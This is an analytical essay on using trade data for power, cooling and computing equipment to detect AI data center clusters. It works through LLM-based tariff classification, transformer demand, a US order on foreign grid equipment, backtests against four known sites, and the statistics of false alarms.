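### Sorting the tariff schedule with a language model

In *Trade in AI-Related Products* (2026), Michael Waugh, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, tried to measure trade in all the equipment used in AI infrastructure, from chips to cooling equipment. He used a large language model to rate the relevance of 18,364 ten-digit product codes to AI infrastructure as high, medium or low. *Much more than microchips* (Horwich, 2026) explains that the model first compared each code with information from the North American Industry Classification System,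 the standard list of industries. The model rated 645 codes, or 3.5 percent, as high.

Those 645 codes made up 23 percent of American imports by value in 2025, up from 15 percent in 2023. Imports under them grew 73 percent over the two years, while other imports grew 3 percent. Before 2024 the two groups grew at almost the same rate, so the timing fits the AI boom well.

Waugh got similar results with different prompts and with a coarser matching method that did not use a language model. He also had the model output a reason for each classification so that readers can look for mistakes. These checks make it unlikely that the result depends on the wording of one prompt. They don't show how much of the trade under each code goes to data centers, which would require information about buyers. For example, the 645 codes include refined copper cathodes, whose import value has risen by 150 percent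 since 2023, but houses, cars and power lines use a lot of copper, as data centers do.

The 23 percent is therefore the share of imports under AI-relevant codes, and AI data centers must have bought a smaller share. The gap is probably modest for computing hardware, which is about half of the total. The other half is mainly electrical, networking and cooling equipment. As Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026) points out, the same cooling systems go into apartment buildings and office towers. Waugh's figures are also in dollars, so they do not separate higher prices from larger quantities.

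A rough calculation gives an upper limit on how much of the second half can be new demand from data centers. According to Waugh's paper, as quoted in Conversable Economist's *How AI Boosts International Trade* (2026), imports of computing hardware have grown by "triple digits" since 2023. The calculation sets the 2025 total at 100, split evenly between hardware and everything else.

- The total grew by 73 percent, so it was about 58 in 2023.
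- If hardware at least doubled by 2025, it was at most 25 in 2023, and the other goods were at least 33.
- If the other goods had grown by only 3 percent, like the rest of American imports, they would have reached 34 in 2025.
- The boom can therefore explain at most 16 of their 50, or about a third.

That third still includes price rises and extra purchases by other industries. It leaves out what data centers were already buying in 2023, but most imports in the electrical, networking and cooling categories would probably have arrived without the boom.

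Published dollar figures for Waugh's total are inconsistent. The United States imported about $3,450 billion of goods in 2025, and 23 percent of that is roughly $790 billion, but Horwich gives $379 billion. *The AI boom is single-handedly carrying the U.S. import market* (Bove, 2026) gives $265 billion of AI imports and $71 billion of AI exports. The difference between Bove's two figures, $194 billion, equals Waugh's estimate of how much AI widened the trade deficit, so Bove's figures are probably increases caused by the boom, not totals. The shares and growth rates are safer to use than the dollar figures.

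The Coalition's rival estimate is cruder, adding up nine categories of equipment that were worth $653 billion, or 18.6 percent of imports, in 2025. Those categories include every imported lithium-ion battery, although the Coalition mentions that General Motors is importing Chinese ones for an electric car.

Mexico supplied 34.6 percent of the cooling equipment in Waugh's classification in 2024 and 2025, according to México, ¿Cómo Vamos?'s *AI infrastructure is a North American economic security issue* (2026), and it receives about a third of American exports of AI-related goods. Waugh believes that some of these goods cross the border several times as factories on each side add parts. Someone looking for hidden clusters in Mexico would see a large inflow of AI equipment, but much of it goes back to the United States in finished products.

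### How much of the demand comes from data centers

Wood Mackenzie's estimates for different types of transformer give some idea of who is buying. Cuthrell (2025), in *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows*, reports how much American demand has grown since 2019:

| Type | Growth in demand | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Generator step-up | 274% | Connecting power plants to the grid |
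| High-voltage power transformers | 116% | Transmission grids and large industrial sites |
| Three-phase pad-mounted | 77% | Data centers, factories, shops, solar and wind farms |
| Single-phase pad-mounted | 39% | Houses |
| Pole-top | 30% | Houses and small businesses |

Demand has grown fastest for generator step-up transformers, which a data center needs only if it has its own power station. Data centers may have caused some of this growth indirectly, because utilities build power plants to serve them. But solar farms, wind farms and batteries need these transformers regardless of who uses their power.

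Demand for three-phase pad-mounted transformers can be used to roughly estimate how much data centers and other new projects have added. If the 30 percent growth in pole-top units reflects ordinary replacement and new housing, and demand for three-phase units would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the remaining growth is 47 percentage points, or 27 percent of current demand for three-phase units. That 27 percent includes demand from new factories, solar farms and wind farms as well as data centers.

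For large transformers, it is easier to start from the planned projects. The Coalition cites an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that developers planned 12 GW of new data centers for 2026, only a third of which was under construction in April. The Coalition also reports that developers planned to add 19.6 GW of large batteries to the grid in 2025. The table converts these plans into transformer capacity, assuming a full set of spares for the data centers, as in the earlier 100 MW example, and no spares for the batteries.

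| Buyer | Capacity needed in a year |
|---|---|
| Data centers planned for 2026 | 24,000 MVA |
| The third under construction in April | 8,000 MVA |
| Grid batteries planned for 2025 | 19,600 MVA |
| Replacement of distribution substations | 15,000 to 150,000 MVA |

The last row is a guess based on Parshall's count of 60,000 distribution substations, each handling 10 to 100 MW. If their transformers last 40 years on average, utilities have to replace the transformers in 1,500 substations every year. Many substations are small, so the true figure is probably in the lower part of the range. Even so, replacement alone could easily require more transformer capacity than all the data centers planned for 2026. The table also leaves out demand from solar farms, wind farms, factories and the transmission grid.

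The data centers planned for 2026 would need about 240 transformers of 100 MVA and 4,080 pad-mounted ones of 3 MVA. These transformers could make up a good part of a count like the 8,000, but only if it included small transformers.

Other evidence also suggests a mixture of buyers. Wood Mackenzie attributes the growth in transformer demand to rising electricity use, clean energy projects and aging equipment. Electricity use has risen 7 percent since 2020, after falling 1 percent over the previous decade. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) forecast that transformer demand would stay strong even with fewer renewable energy projects, so renewables cannot be the only major cause.

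The last complication is that buyers import equipment early to avoid tariffs. This is easiest to see for batteries, which manufacturers make in bulk and buyers can store. Imports of lithium-ion batteries rose 26 percent in 2024 to nearly $24 billion, and China's monthly battery exports to the United States reached a record that December as buyers tried to get ahead of new restrictions. Imports fell to about $20 billion in 2025. Part of the 2024 increase therefore came from early buying rather than new construction.

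Buyers cannot bring forward deliveries of large transformers in the same way, because factories build them to order and have long waiting lists. Buyers could get a finished unit through customs a month early, but they could not double a year's deliveries. Tariff exemptions also gave buyers of computing hardware less reason to rush. About 69 percent of AI-related imports by value were on at least one list of exemptions, and the average tariff on these goods at the end of 2025 was 4.5 percent, compared with 12.1 percent for other goods. The main exemption was for consumer electronics, so it probably helped buyers of servers more than buyers of transformers.

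### Large Chinese transformers as a clue

US imports of Chinese transformers above 100 MVA are a fairly specific sign of data center demand. In Wood Mackenzie's *US executive order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment set to worsen critical transformer shortage*, Boucher says the transformer shortage is worst in this size range, and that data centers have turned to Chinese manufacturers to get these units sooner. Wood Mackenzie estimates an overall shortage of 15 percent for power transformers in 2026 and 8 percent for substations.

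If utilities avoid Chinese suppliers and data centers use them, a large transformer from China is much more likely than others to be for a data center. As an invented example, suppose the United States imports 500 transformers above 100 MVA in a year and 50 of them, or 10 percent, go to data centers. If 60 of the 500 are Chinese and data centers buy 40 of those, then 67 percent of the Chinese units go to data centers. The American import line for units above 100 MVA, filtered by origin, would therefore be far more useful than the total for 8504.23.

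This clue depends on American utilities tending to avoid Chinese transformers for political reasons. In Southeast Asia or the Middle East, where utilities routinely buy them, the same record would be very weak evidence of a data center.

The shortage also limits what import totals can show. When buyers want more transformers than factories can deliver, imports measure what the factories shipped. A data center that pays extra to move up the queue may delay a utility's order, so that total imports stay the same while the number going to data centers rises.

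The size of the market is uncertain. Wood Mackenzie says the American market for transformers above 10 MVA has grown by nearly 300 percent since 2020, but it also estimated that demand for high-voltage power transformers had grown by 116 percent since 2019. Rising prices could explain the gap. If the first figure measures value and the second measures volume, average prices would have risen by about 85 percent. The figures also cover different periods and perhaps different sizes of transformer, which could account for some of the difference.

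### Executive Order 14420

On 26 August 2026, President Trump signed an order that could remove the clue from Chinese transformers. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* covers the purchase, import and installation of foreign-made equipment for the high-voltage grid. It cites the risk of sabotage through hidden digital access and the risk that foreign suppliers could cut off deliveries. (Some law firms and consultants call it Executive Order 14421.)

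The order prohibits a transaction only if the Secretary of Energy determines that it involves a "Covered Foreign Entity" and poses an undue or unacceptable risk. Covered entities include countries under an American arms embargo and companies their governments control, and the Secretary can add others. Wood Mackenzie counts 24 countries the order could affect, with China by far the most important. It estimates the affected imports at more than $22 billion since the start of 2025. Transformers can be only a small part of that, since all Chinese goods under heading 8504 came to $3.6 billion in 2025. Batteries are probably the largest part.

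The list of equipment includes much of what a data center buys:

- substation transformers
- high-voltage circuit breakers
- turbines
- backup generators
- battery storage
- uninterruptible power supplies that support critical infrastructure

But the order applies to equipment for the "bulk-power system," which includes transmission lines of 69 kilovolts or more and excludes local distribution. A data center's private substation on a 138-kilovolt line is above the voltage threshold, but it may not count as part of the grid because it serves a single customer. Wood Mackenzie considers this uncertainty important because data centers are the main American buyers of large Chinese transformers.

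If the order does cover them, buyers and manufacturers could respond in several ways, some of which look alike in trade statistics.

| Response | Effect on American import figures |
|---|---|
| Buyers switch to Korea, Japan or Mexico | China's share falls and the total changes little |
| Traders give Chinese transformers a false origin | China's share falls and the total changes little |
| Chinese companies finish transformers in the United States | Fewer transformers and more parts |
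| Buyers wait for other suppliers | The total falls, then recovers |

The third response is possible because the order defines "foreign-produced" as not manufactured, produced or assembled in the United States. A narrow reading of that definition would exempt a transformer assembled in Texas, even if its parts were Chinese. The fourth response is likely to be common at first because Japanese and Korean manufacturers have waiting times of up to three years, according to the Citigroup analyst.

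The order's effects may also take a long time to appear. It applies to transactions begun after it was signed, although under another clause its prohibitions apply regardless of earlier contracts. If the Energy Department lets earlier purchases go ahead, a transformer bought from China in August 2026 that takes 20 months to build and spends two months at sea would arrive in June 2028. Imports from China could therefore legally stay high for almost two years after the order.

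Much depends on decisions the Energy Department has yet to make, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The order gave the department 120 days to publish rules. According to McGuireWoods' *DOE Issues Request for Information on Securing U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026), public comments were due around 9 October and final rules are due around 24 December. Ampyx Cyber's *EO 14421 RFI* (2026) identifies the most important questions as how to define "foreign-produced" and how to treat equipment already in use. Trabish (2026), in *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*, reports that companies in the industry support securing the grid but argue that the rules should depend on what equipment can do, not where it comes from.

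The rules could be late. Trump issued a similar order in May 2020 and gave the department 150 days to write the rules. In October, after the deadline had passed, an official told the trade magazine POWER that even a proposed rule would not appear until later in the fall. Meanwhile, companies did not know which components they could safely buy. If that happens again, nervous buyers could cut imports from China before any prohibition takes effect.

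The order could also create better records than customs data. It directs officials to recommend ways to identify and inventory risky equipment already on the grid, and it allows the department to license transactions that would otherwise be illegal. An inventory could list where each large Chinese transformer stands, and a license application would normally name the buyer. If the rules cover data centers, American officials could use those files to find a site without first separating its transformers from other buyers'.

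## Testing trade signals against known AI clusters

Researchers know the location, approximate size and construction dates of dozens of large AI clusters. They could therefore test whether import figures would have revealed these clusters to someone who did not already know about them. No one appears to have published such a test for power or cooling equipment.

The closest published comparison uses national totals. De Soyres and colleagues show that the United States and China drove the growth in both AI computing capacity and imports of servers and related parts in 2024. That match was easy to find because both countries were building on a huge scale. The calculations and cases below illustrate how a backtest could work, but none is a completed test.

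### Designing the test

A backtest needs a dated list of clusters. The best public list is Epoch AI's database, which covers 96 sites totaling 15.1 GW of IT power. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers learn of sites through news reports, company announcements and other databases. They then use satellite images and permits to determine when land clearing began, when the roofs went on and how much cooling equipment is installed. Their estimate of a site's IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time.

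Epoch AI estimates that the list covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. A country with no listed site may still have a cluster, so a trade signal that looks like a false alarm there could be correct. Sites below 100 MW are the most likely to be missing.

The listed sites also attracted public attention, usually because their owners announced them. The builder of a hidden cluster would take more care to avoid notice, so the share of listed sites that a test detects is a best case for how many hidden clusters it would find. Because most of the sites are in the United States and share one set of import figures, 96 sites provide far fewer than 96 independent tests.

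An analyst should settle the rest of the design before looking at any import figures.

| Part of the test | A reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| Product codes | 8504.23 for substation transformers, 8502.13 for large diesel sets, 8418.61 and 8418.69 together for chillers |
| Forecast of normal imports | Average of the previous five years, adjusted for the country's imports of other machinery |
| Time window | 3 to 15 months before each phase of the site starts running |
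| Comparison countries | Countries of similar size and growth with no listed cluster |
| Data | Figures as first published, without later corrections |
| Score | Share of clusters detected, false alarms per country and year, days of warning |

Choosing the codes in advance matters because a search through many codes will nearly always turn up an apparent signal by chance. If each of 20 codes has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the codes vary independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent.

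It is better to count the time window for trade data back from the date when each phase of a site started running. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites Epoch AI tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, so a window that covered the longest projects would include years of unrelated trade.

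Comparing a country's trade figures with those of other countries filters out changes that affect them all, such as a worldwide rise in prices. Chupilkin and colleagues used this method in their study of trade with Russia's neighbors.

### When a build stands out

Whether a build triggers an alarm depends on how its imports compare with the country's normal month-to-month variation:

B > k × σ × √m

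Here B is the value of the equipment the build adds to imports, m is the number of months over which it arrives, and the standard deviation σ measures how far monthly imports typically differ from the forecast. The analyst chooses k. If imports followed a bell curve, a k of 2 would give a false alarm in about one month in 44, and a k of 3 in about one month in 740. The formula uses a square root because independent ups and downs partly cancel out over several months.

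A build whose imports exactly equal this threshold has only a 50% chance of being detected, because ordinary imports may be low when its equipment arrives.

*Malaysia*, a page of trade data on liquid-filled transformers above 10 MVA, lists the country's imports as $69.5 million in 2015, $53.7 million in 2016, and between $48 million and $50 million in each of the next three years. The standard deviation of the five annual figures is $8.8 million. If months vary independently, the monthly standard deviation is about $2.5 million.

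The United States imported $890.7 million of the same transformers in 2019, about 16 times Malaysia's average. If both countries' imports consist of independent shipments of similar size, the standard deviation grows with the square root of the total, so the American figure would be about four times Malaysia's, or $10 million. The true figure is probably higher, because an economic boom affects many buyers at once.

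The hypothetical 100 MW site needs two 100 MVA transformers, and a 1 GW site would need twenty at the same ratio. Each transformer would cost about $0.9 million at CLASP's 2013 prices, or $5.5 million at the landed price in the imaginary Malaysian case. The actual 2019 price was probably between the two. The table uses a k of 3.

| | Malaysia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold if everything arrives in one month | $7.6 million | $31 million |
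| Threshold if arrivals are spread over a year | $26 million | $107 million |
| 100 MW build, worth $1.8 million to $11 million | Detectable only in one month and at the higher price | Not detectable |
| 1 GW build, worth $18 million to $110 million | Detectable in one month, or over a year at the higher price | Detectable only at the higher price, and barely over a year |

Twenty large transformers are unlikely to arrive in a single month, so the yearly threshold is more realistic for a 1 GW site. The American result is also out of date. Wood Mackenzie says the whole market for these transformers has grown by nearly 300 percent since 2020. If imports have grown as much, σ has at least doubled, even if prices have not changed. The yearly threshold would then be at least $215 million, and a 1 GW build would no longer trigger an alarm.

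The Malaysian result depends heavily on one year. Without 2015, the standard deviation of the annual figures would be $2.3 million, and even a 100 MW build could exceed the yearly threshold at the higher price. But 2015 may not have been an anomaly. The growth rate given with the figures implies that Malaysia imported about $33 million of these transformers in 2014, so imports doubled in a year, long before the AI boom.

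Monthly figures can vary even more. According to CEIC's *Malaysia Imports*, imports of circuit breakers for less than 72.5 kilovolts rose from 11.4 million ringgit (RM) in January 2025 to RM22.6 million in February, then fell to RM11.5 million in March. Monthly imports of isolating switches since 2000 had a median of RM3.9 million and peaked at RM80.1 million in September 2012, about twenty times the median. Jumps this large are much more common in real trade than a bell curve predicts, so a threshold of three standard deviations will produce false alarms far more often than the one month in 740 that the curve predicts.

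An analyst could instead flag a month only when its imports exceed those of, say, 99 percent of earlier months. This rule does not assume that imports follow a bell curve, but it needs a long series of monthly data, and a few big past grid projects could set the threshold too high for a data center's imports to reach.

Adding more codes has a similar drawback. In 2019, Malaysia imported another $30.8 million of liquid-filled transformers between 650 and 10,000 kVA, and $57.7 million of other transformers of 500 kVA and above, which are mainly dry-type. Adding both codes would capture more of a site's equipment, but the ordinary trade counted with it would nearly triple, from $50 million to $138 million.

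Better chips will also make clusters harder to detect. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, chip performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, computing that needs 1 GW in 2026 would need about 100 MW in 2031, and a cluster that would have stood out in Malaysia's imports could become too small to distinguish from ordinary trade.

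### Four sites with known dates

The next table lists Epoch AI's dates and estimates for four sites whose equipment came from very different places.

| Site | Land clearing | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | June 2023 | 50 MW in December 2024, 240 MW in January 2026, 473 MW in October 2026 |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | June 2025 | 200 MW expected in December 2026, 1,000 MW in January 2028 |
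| Colossus 2, United States | February 2025 | 239 MW in October 2025, 490 MW in April 2026, 946 MW in June 2026 |
| Huawei Horinger, China | October 2023 | 42 MW in June 2025, 87 MW in May 2026, 170 MW in August 2026 |

Every site in the table grew in stages. If an analyst keeps updating the forecast with recent import figures, the first stage will raise the forecast and make later stages look normal. The forecast should therefore use only figures from before construction began.

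### Johor: servers stand out more than transformers

Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that the site in Johor, Malaysia, uses Nvidia's H100 and B300 chips. These must have come from abroad, either in finished servers or as parts for local assembly. Epoch AI does not identify the suppliers of the site's transformers, generators or chillers.

The site added 190 MW of IT power between December 2024 and January 2026. At Epoch AI's standard cost of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networking, the computing equipment cost about $4.9 billion, or roughly RM20 billion. If the whole site draws 1.4 MW for each megawatt of IT power and has a full set of spare transformers, the expansion needed about 530 MVA of new substation capacity. At the two prices used earlier, this capacity would cost between $5 million and $29 million.

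The higher figure barely exceeds Malaysia's yearly threshold of $26 million, while the servers cost at least 170 times as much as the transformers. Server codes are therefore a much better place to look for Nusajaya, as long as its servers were imported complete and declared under the usual codes.

The broadest Malaysian figures don't clearly show the expansion. They cover capital goods, a category for machinery and equipment that normally includes servers.

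| Month | Change in capital goods imports from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | +114.1% |
| January 2026 | −20.7% |
| July 2026 | +24.0% |

The January figure, from the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics*, covers the month when, according to Epoch AI, the site grew to 240 MW. Servers have to arrive before they can run, so this figure is not evidence against the method. The April figure, which Coloma (2025) reports in *Malaysia Imports Hit All-Time High*, falls within the window, but imports of industrial transport equipment rose even faster that month than imports of other capital goods. Such purchases can matter a lot. In CEIC's figures, imports of large aircraft alone fell by RM1.1 billion between February and March 2025.

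The July figure comes from *Malaysia Imports Hit New Peak* (Husna, 2026). Malaysia's total imports also reached a record that month, growing 36.4 percent, so capital goods grew more slowly than imports as a whole. Nusajaya was preparing to add another 233 MW.

Heading 8504 would not be much better for this search. OEC puts Malaysia's 2022 imports of electrical transformers at $1.9 billion and its exports at $1.86 billion, apparently for the whole heading. Even the higher estimate for Nusajaya's new transformers is 1.5 percent of the import figure.

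The figures for large transformers end in 2019, so they provide a baseline but cannot show whether imports rose during construction. A test would use monthly data from 2020 onward. Even a clear rise would not single out Nusajaya, because DayOne has a second AI site at Kempas, also in Johor.

### Abu Dhabi: an uncertain opening date

Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (October 2025) reported that the first fifth of the 1 GW site was due to open in 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) projects 200 MW of IT power by December. Reported export agreements would let the Emirati company G42, the software company Oracle or both acquire 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. These agreements limit purchases but do not show how many chips have arrived.

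Less is known about the other equipment. Epoch AI lists even the type of cooling as unknown, so an analyst would have to check the codes for both chillers and cooling towers.

On the assumptions used for Nusajaya, the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would need 560 MVA of substation transformers, worth $5 million to $31 million. The United Arab Emirates was the world's third-largest importer of transformers above 10 MVA in 2019, behind Saudi Arabia, so it probably buys too many of them for this purchase to stand out. Saudi Arabia's imports of these transformers rose by 77.8 percent that year, or about $74 million, more than twice the higher estimate. If grid spending in the Emirates can change as quickly, even a sharp rise in transformer imports would be weak evidence of a cluster.

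The expected opening date also complicates a backtest. Epoch AI based the date partly on a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, which has been delayed by more than a year and is now due in the same month. If the Ajman center's transformers arrived on the original schedule, a window of 3 to 15 months before the new date could miss them. If they arrived late, they would fall in the same months as Stargate UAE's equipment, and the national total would show one large purchase instead of two.

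The test would at least have a clear starting date, because land clearing began in June 2025. The analyst could forecast imports from data up to May 2025 and look for an unusual rise in the following 18 months. Figures for the last of those months will not be available until 2027 at the earliest.

### Colossus 2: a huge site with few necessary imports

Colossus 2, on the border between Tennessee and Mississippi, had 946 MW of IT power by June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists it as the second-largest AI data center in the world in November, behind an Amazon site in Indiana.

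According to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, the site had no grid power in May 2026. It ran on about 59 mobile gas turbines with a combined capacity of 1.3 GW, parked at a former power plant in Mississippi. Cleanview identifies models from Solar Turbines and General Electric, both American brands. If the turbines were made in the United States, or had been in American rental fleets for years, they would not appear in recent import figures.

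The site may also have needed few large substation transformers, because its power reaches the buildings over medium-voltage lines. A search based on 8504.23 could therefore miss one of the largest AI data centers ever built.

Cooling equipment might have left more of a trace in trade statistics, but only shortly before the site began operating. Satellite images from 8 September 2025 show 121 air-cooled chillers, and Epoch AI estimates that the first computers were running by 19 October. If the chillers were imported in August, that month's trade figures would normally have appeared in early October, about two weeks before the computers started.

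The chips came from Taiwan in some form, since Taiwan's TSMC makes Nvidia's processors. At Epoch AI's standard cost, the computing equipment for the first 239 MW was worth about $6.2 billion. American trade with Taiwan under the three server codes was $13 billion in July 2025. At that monthly rate, the equipment would have made up about 12 percent of the trade if it arrived over four months. Many other American sites were buying the same products at the time.

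A better test may come from equipment that has not arrived yet. Cleanview lists xAI's 1,900 MW order from Doosan as five gas turbines. An analyst could record a prediction now that five machines of about 380 MW each will appear in American imports from South Korea, under code 8411.82, or under 8502.39 if they ship as complete sets. Doosan may sell similar turbines to other American customers, so the prediction should include the expected number, weight and value of xAI's turbines.

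### Horinger: when the suppliers are domestic

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site, in Inner Mongolia, had 170 MW of IT power in August 2026, all of it for Huawei's own Ascend chips. No public source shows that any of its power or cooling equipment came from abroad, and China had little need to import it. China is a major exporter of transformers, and Global Times' *Chinese companies provide reliable products, solutions to meet rising global demand* (2026) quotes a customs official as saying that these exports rose 22.5 percent in the first three quarters of 2026.

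If domestic factories supplied everything, B in the detection condition is zero, and no choice of code or threshold will reveal the cluster. Any drop in exports caused by the domestic demand would also be far too small to detect. On the earlier assumptions, Horinger's substation would need about 480 MVA of transformers, worth at most $26 million, while China exported $8.9 billion of transformers in 2025.

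Chip imports would not have helped either. De Soyres and colleagues found that China's imports under the three server codes fell in the second quarter of 2025, partly because of restrictions on exports to China. Horinger's first building started running in June of that year, so an analyst relying on those imports would have seen a decline as the site opened.

Horinger also shows that inefficient chips do not necessarily make a site easier to detect through trade. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, it has 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity but 18 percent of its IT power. It therefore uses about 2.5 times as much power for the same computing, but China can make the extra transformers and chillers itself.

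Epoch AI used other evidence to date the site's growth. Satellite images showed colored streaks from the cooling towers' spinning fans and water vapor above some of the towers. A local government announcement gave the completion date of another building.

### How likely an alarm is to be true

Even a test that catches most clusters will produce mainly false alarms if undeclared clusters are rare. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is true:

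chance that an alarm is true = p × h ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the chance, before the analyst looks at any import data, that a country is building an undeclared cluster in a given year. The hit rate h is the share of such builds that trigger an alarm, and f is the share of countries with no such build that trigger one.

No one knows p, but it is probably low. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate of about 500 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. If one in a hundred of those were hidden, each in a different country, about 2.5 percent of the world's roughly 200 countries would have one. Undeclared builds of 100 MW or more should be rarer, so the example sets p at 1 percent.

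Suppose the test flags 80 percent of country-years with an undeclared build (h) and 20 percent of those without one (f). The false-alarm rate is high because many countries have a large grid, factory or wind project under way in any given year. If analysts watch 200 countries for five years, they check 1,000 country-years. Suppose ten of these include an undeclared build. Eight of the ten would trigger an alarm, and so would 198 of the other 990. About 4 percent of the alarms, 8 of 206, would be true. Investigators would have to follow up about 41 alarms a year to find one or two clusters.

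A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more clusters. If a higher k cut f to 5 percent and h to 40 percent, there would be 4 true alarms and about 50 false ones. The chance that an alarm is true would rise to only 7 percent.

After the same alarm, a hidden cluster is much more likely if there was already reason to suspect one. If other intelligence suggests a 20 percent chance that a particular country is hiding a cluster, an alarm from the original test raises that to 50 percent.

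Declared data centers can produce the same trade signal as undeclared ones. An analyst can subtract the equipment they should need, but the uncertainty in that estimate could easily exceed the amount needed for a hidden 100 MW site.

### Adding a second indicator

A second indicator helps most if it rarely gives a false alarm. Suppose imports of AI servers jump in 60 percent of undeclared builds and 5 percent of other cases, and satellite images reveal a suspicious site in 90 percent of undeclared builds and 1 percent of other cases. The table applies these invented rates to the same 1,000 country-years and counts an alarm only if all the listed indicators agree.

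| Indicators | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer imports | 8 | 198 | 4% |
| Transformer and server imports, if independent | 4.8 | 10 | 33% |
| Transformer and server imports, if linked | 4.8 | 50 | 9% |
| Transformer imports and satellite images, if independent | 7.2 | 2 | 78% |
| All three, if independent | 4.3 | 0.1 | 98% |

For this purpose, two indicators are independent if a false alarm from one does not make a false alarm from the other more likely. Transformer and server imports often aren't independent, because a declared data center raises both, as does a rush to import before new tariffs. De Soyres and colleagues believe such a rush explains part of the surge in AI-related imports in early 2025. In the linked row, server imports jump in 25 percent of the cases where transformer imports gave a false alarm, which cuts the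 chance that a joint alarm is true from 33 to 9 percent.

The two import tests can also miss the same clusters. Horinger would probably escape both, because its chips and power equipment could all come from Chinese suppliers. A government that falsified its customs records could hide transformers and servers at the same time. In the example, requiring both alarms already reduces the number of clusters detected from 8 to 4.8, and the analyst cannot recover the missed ones by looking at a third set of imports.

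Satellite images are more independent of customs records, since falsifying a declaration does not hide a building. Epoch AI looks for outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation, which together distinguish most AI data centers from warehouses and factories. Baker and colleagues suggest adding infrared images. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that underground data centers may be hard to tell from other underground construction. A chip factory might also both increase transformer imports and look suspicious in satellite images.

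The assumed 90 percent hit rate for images also depends on knowing roughly where to look. Epoch AI found Amazon's sites in Madison County, Mississippi, after reading that they were there. An import alarm covers a whole country, and searching all of it for a 100 MW site would take far longer and probably miss more sites.

Epoch AI's list cannot supply the missing hit rate, because its researchers use satellite images to confirm and date the sites. In a test against the list, images would therefore seem to detect nearly every site, including those no one would have found without a news report. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyze the images. A fair test would give analysts unlabeled images of data centers, factories and empty land in countries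 they had not studied, and count how many of each they classified correctly.
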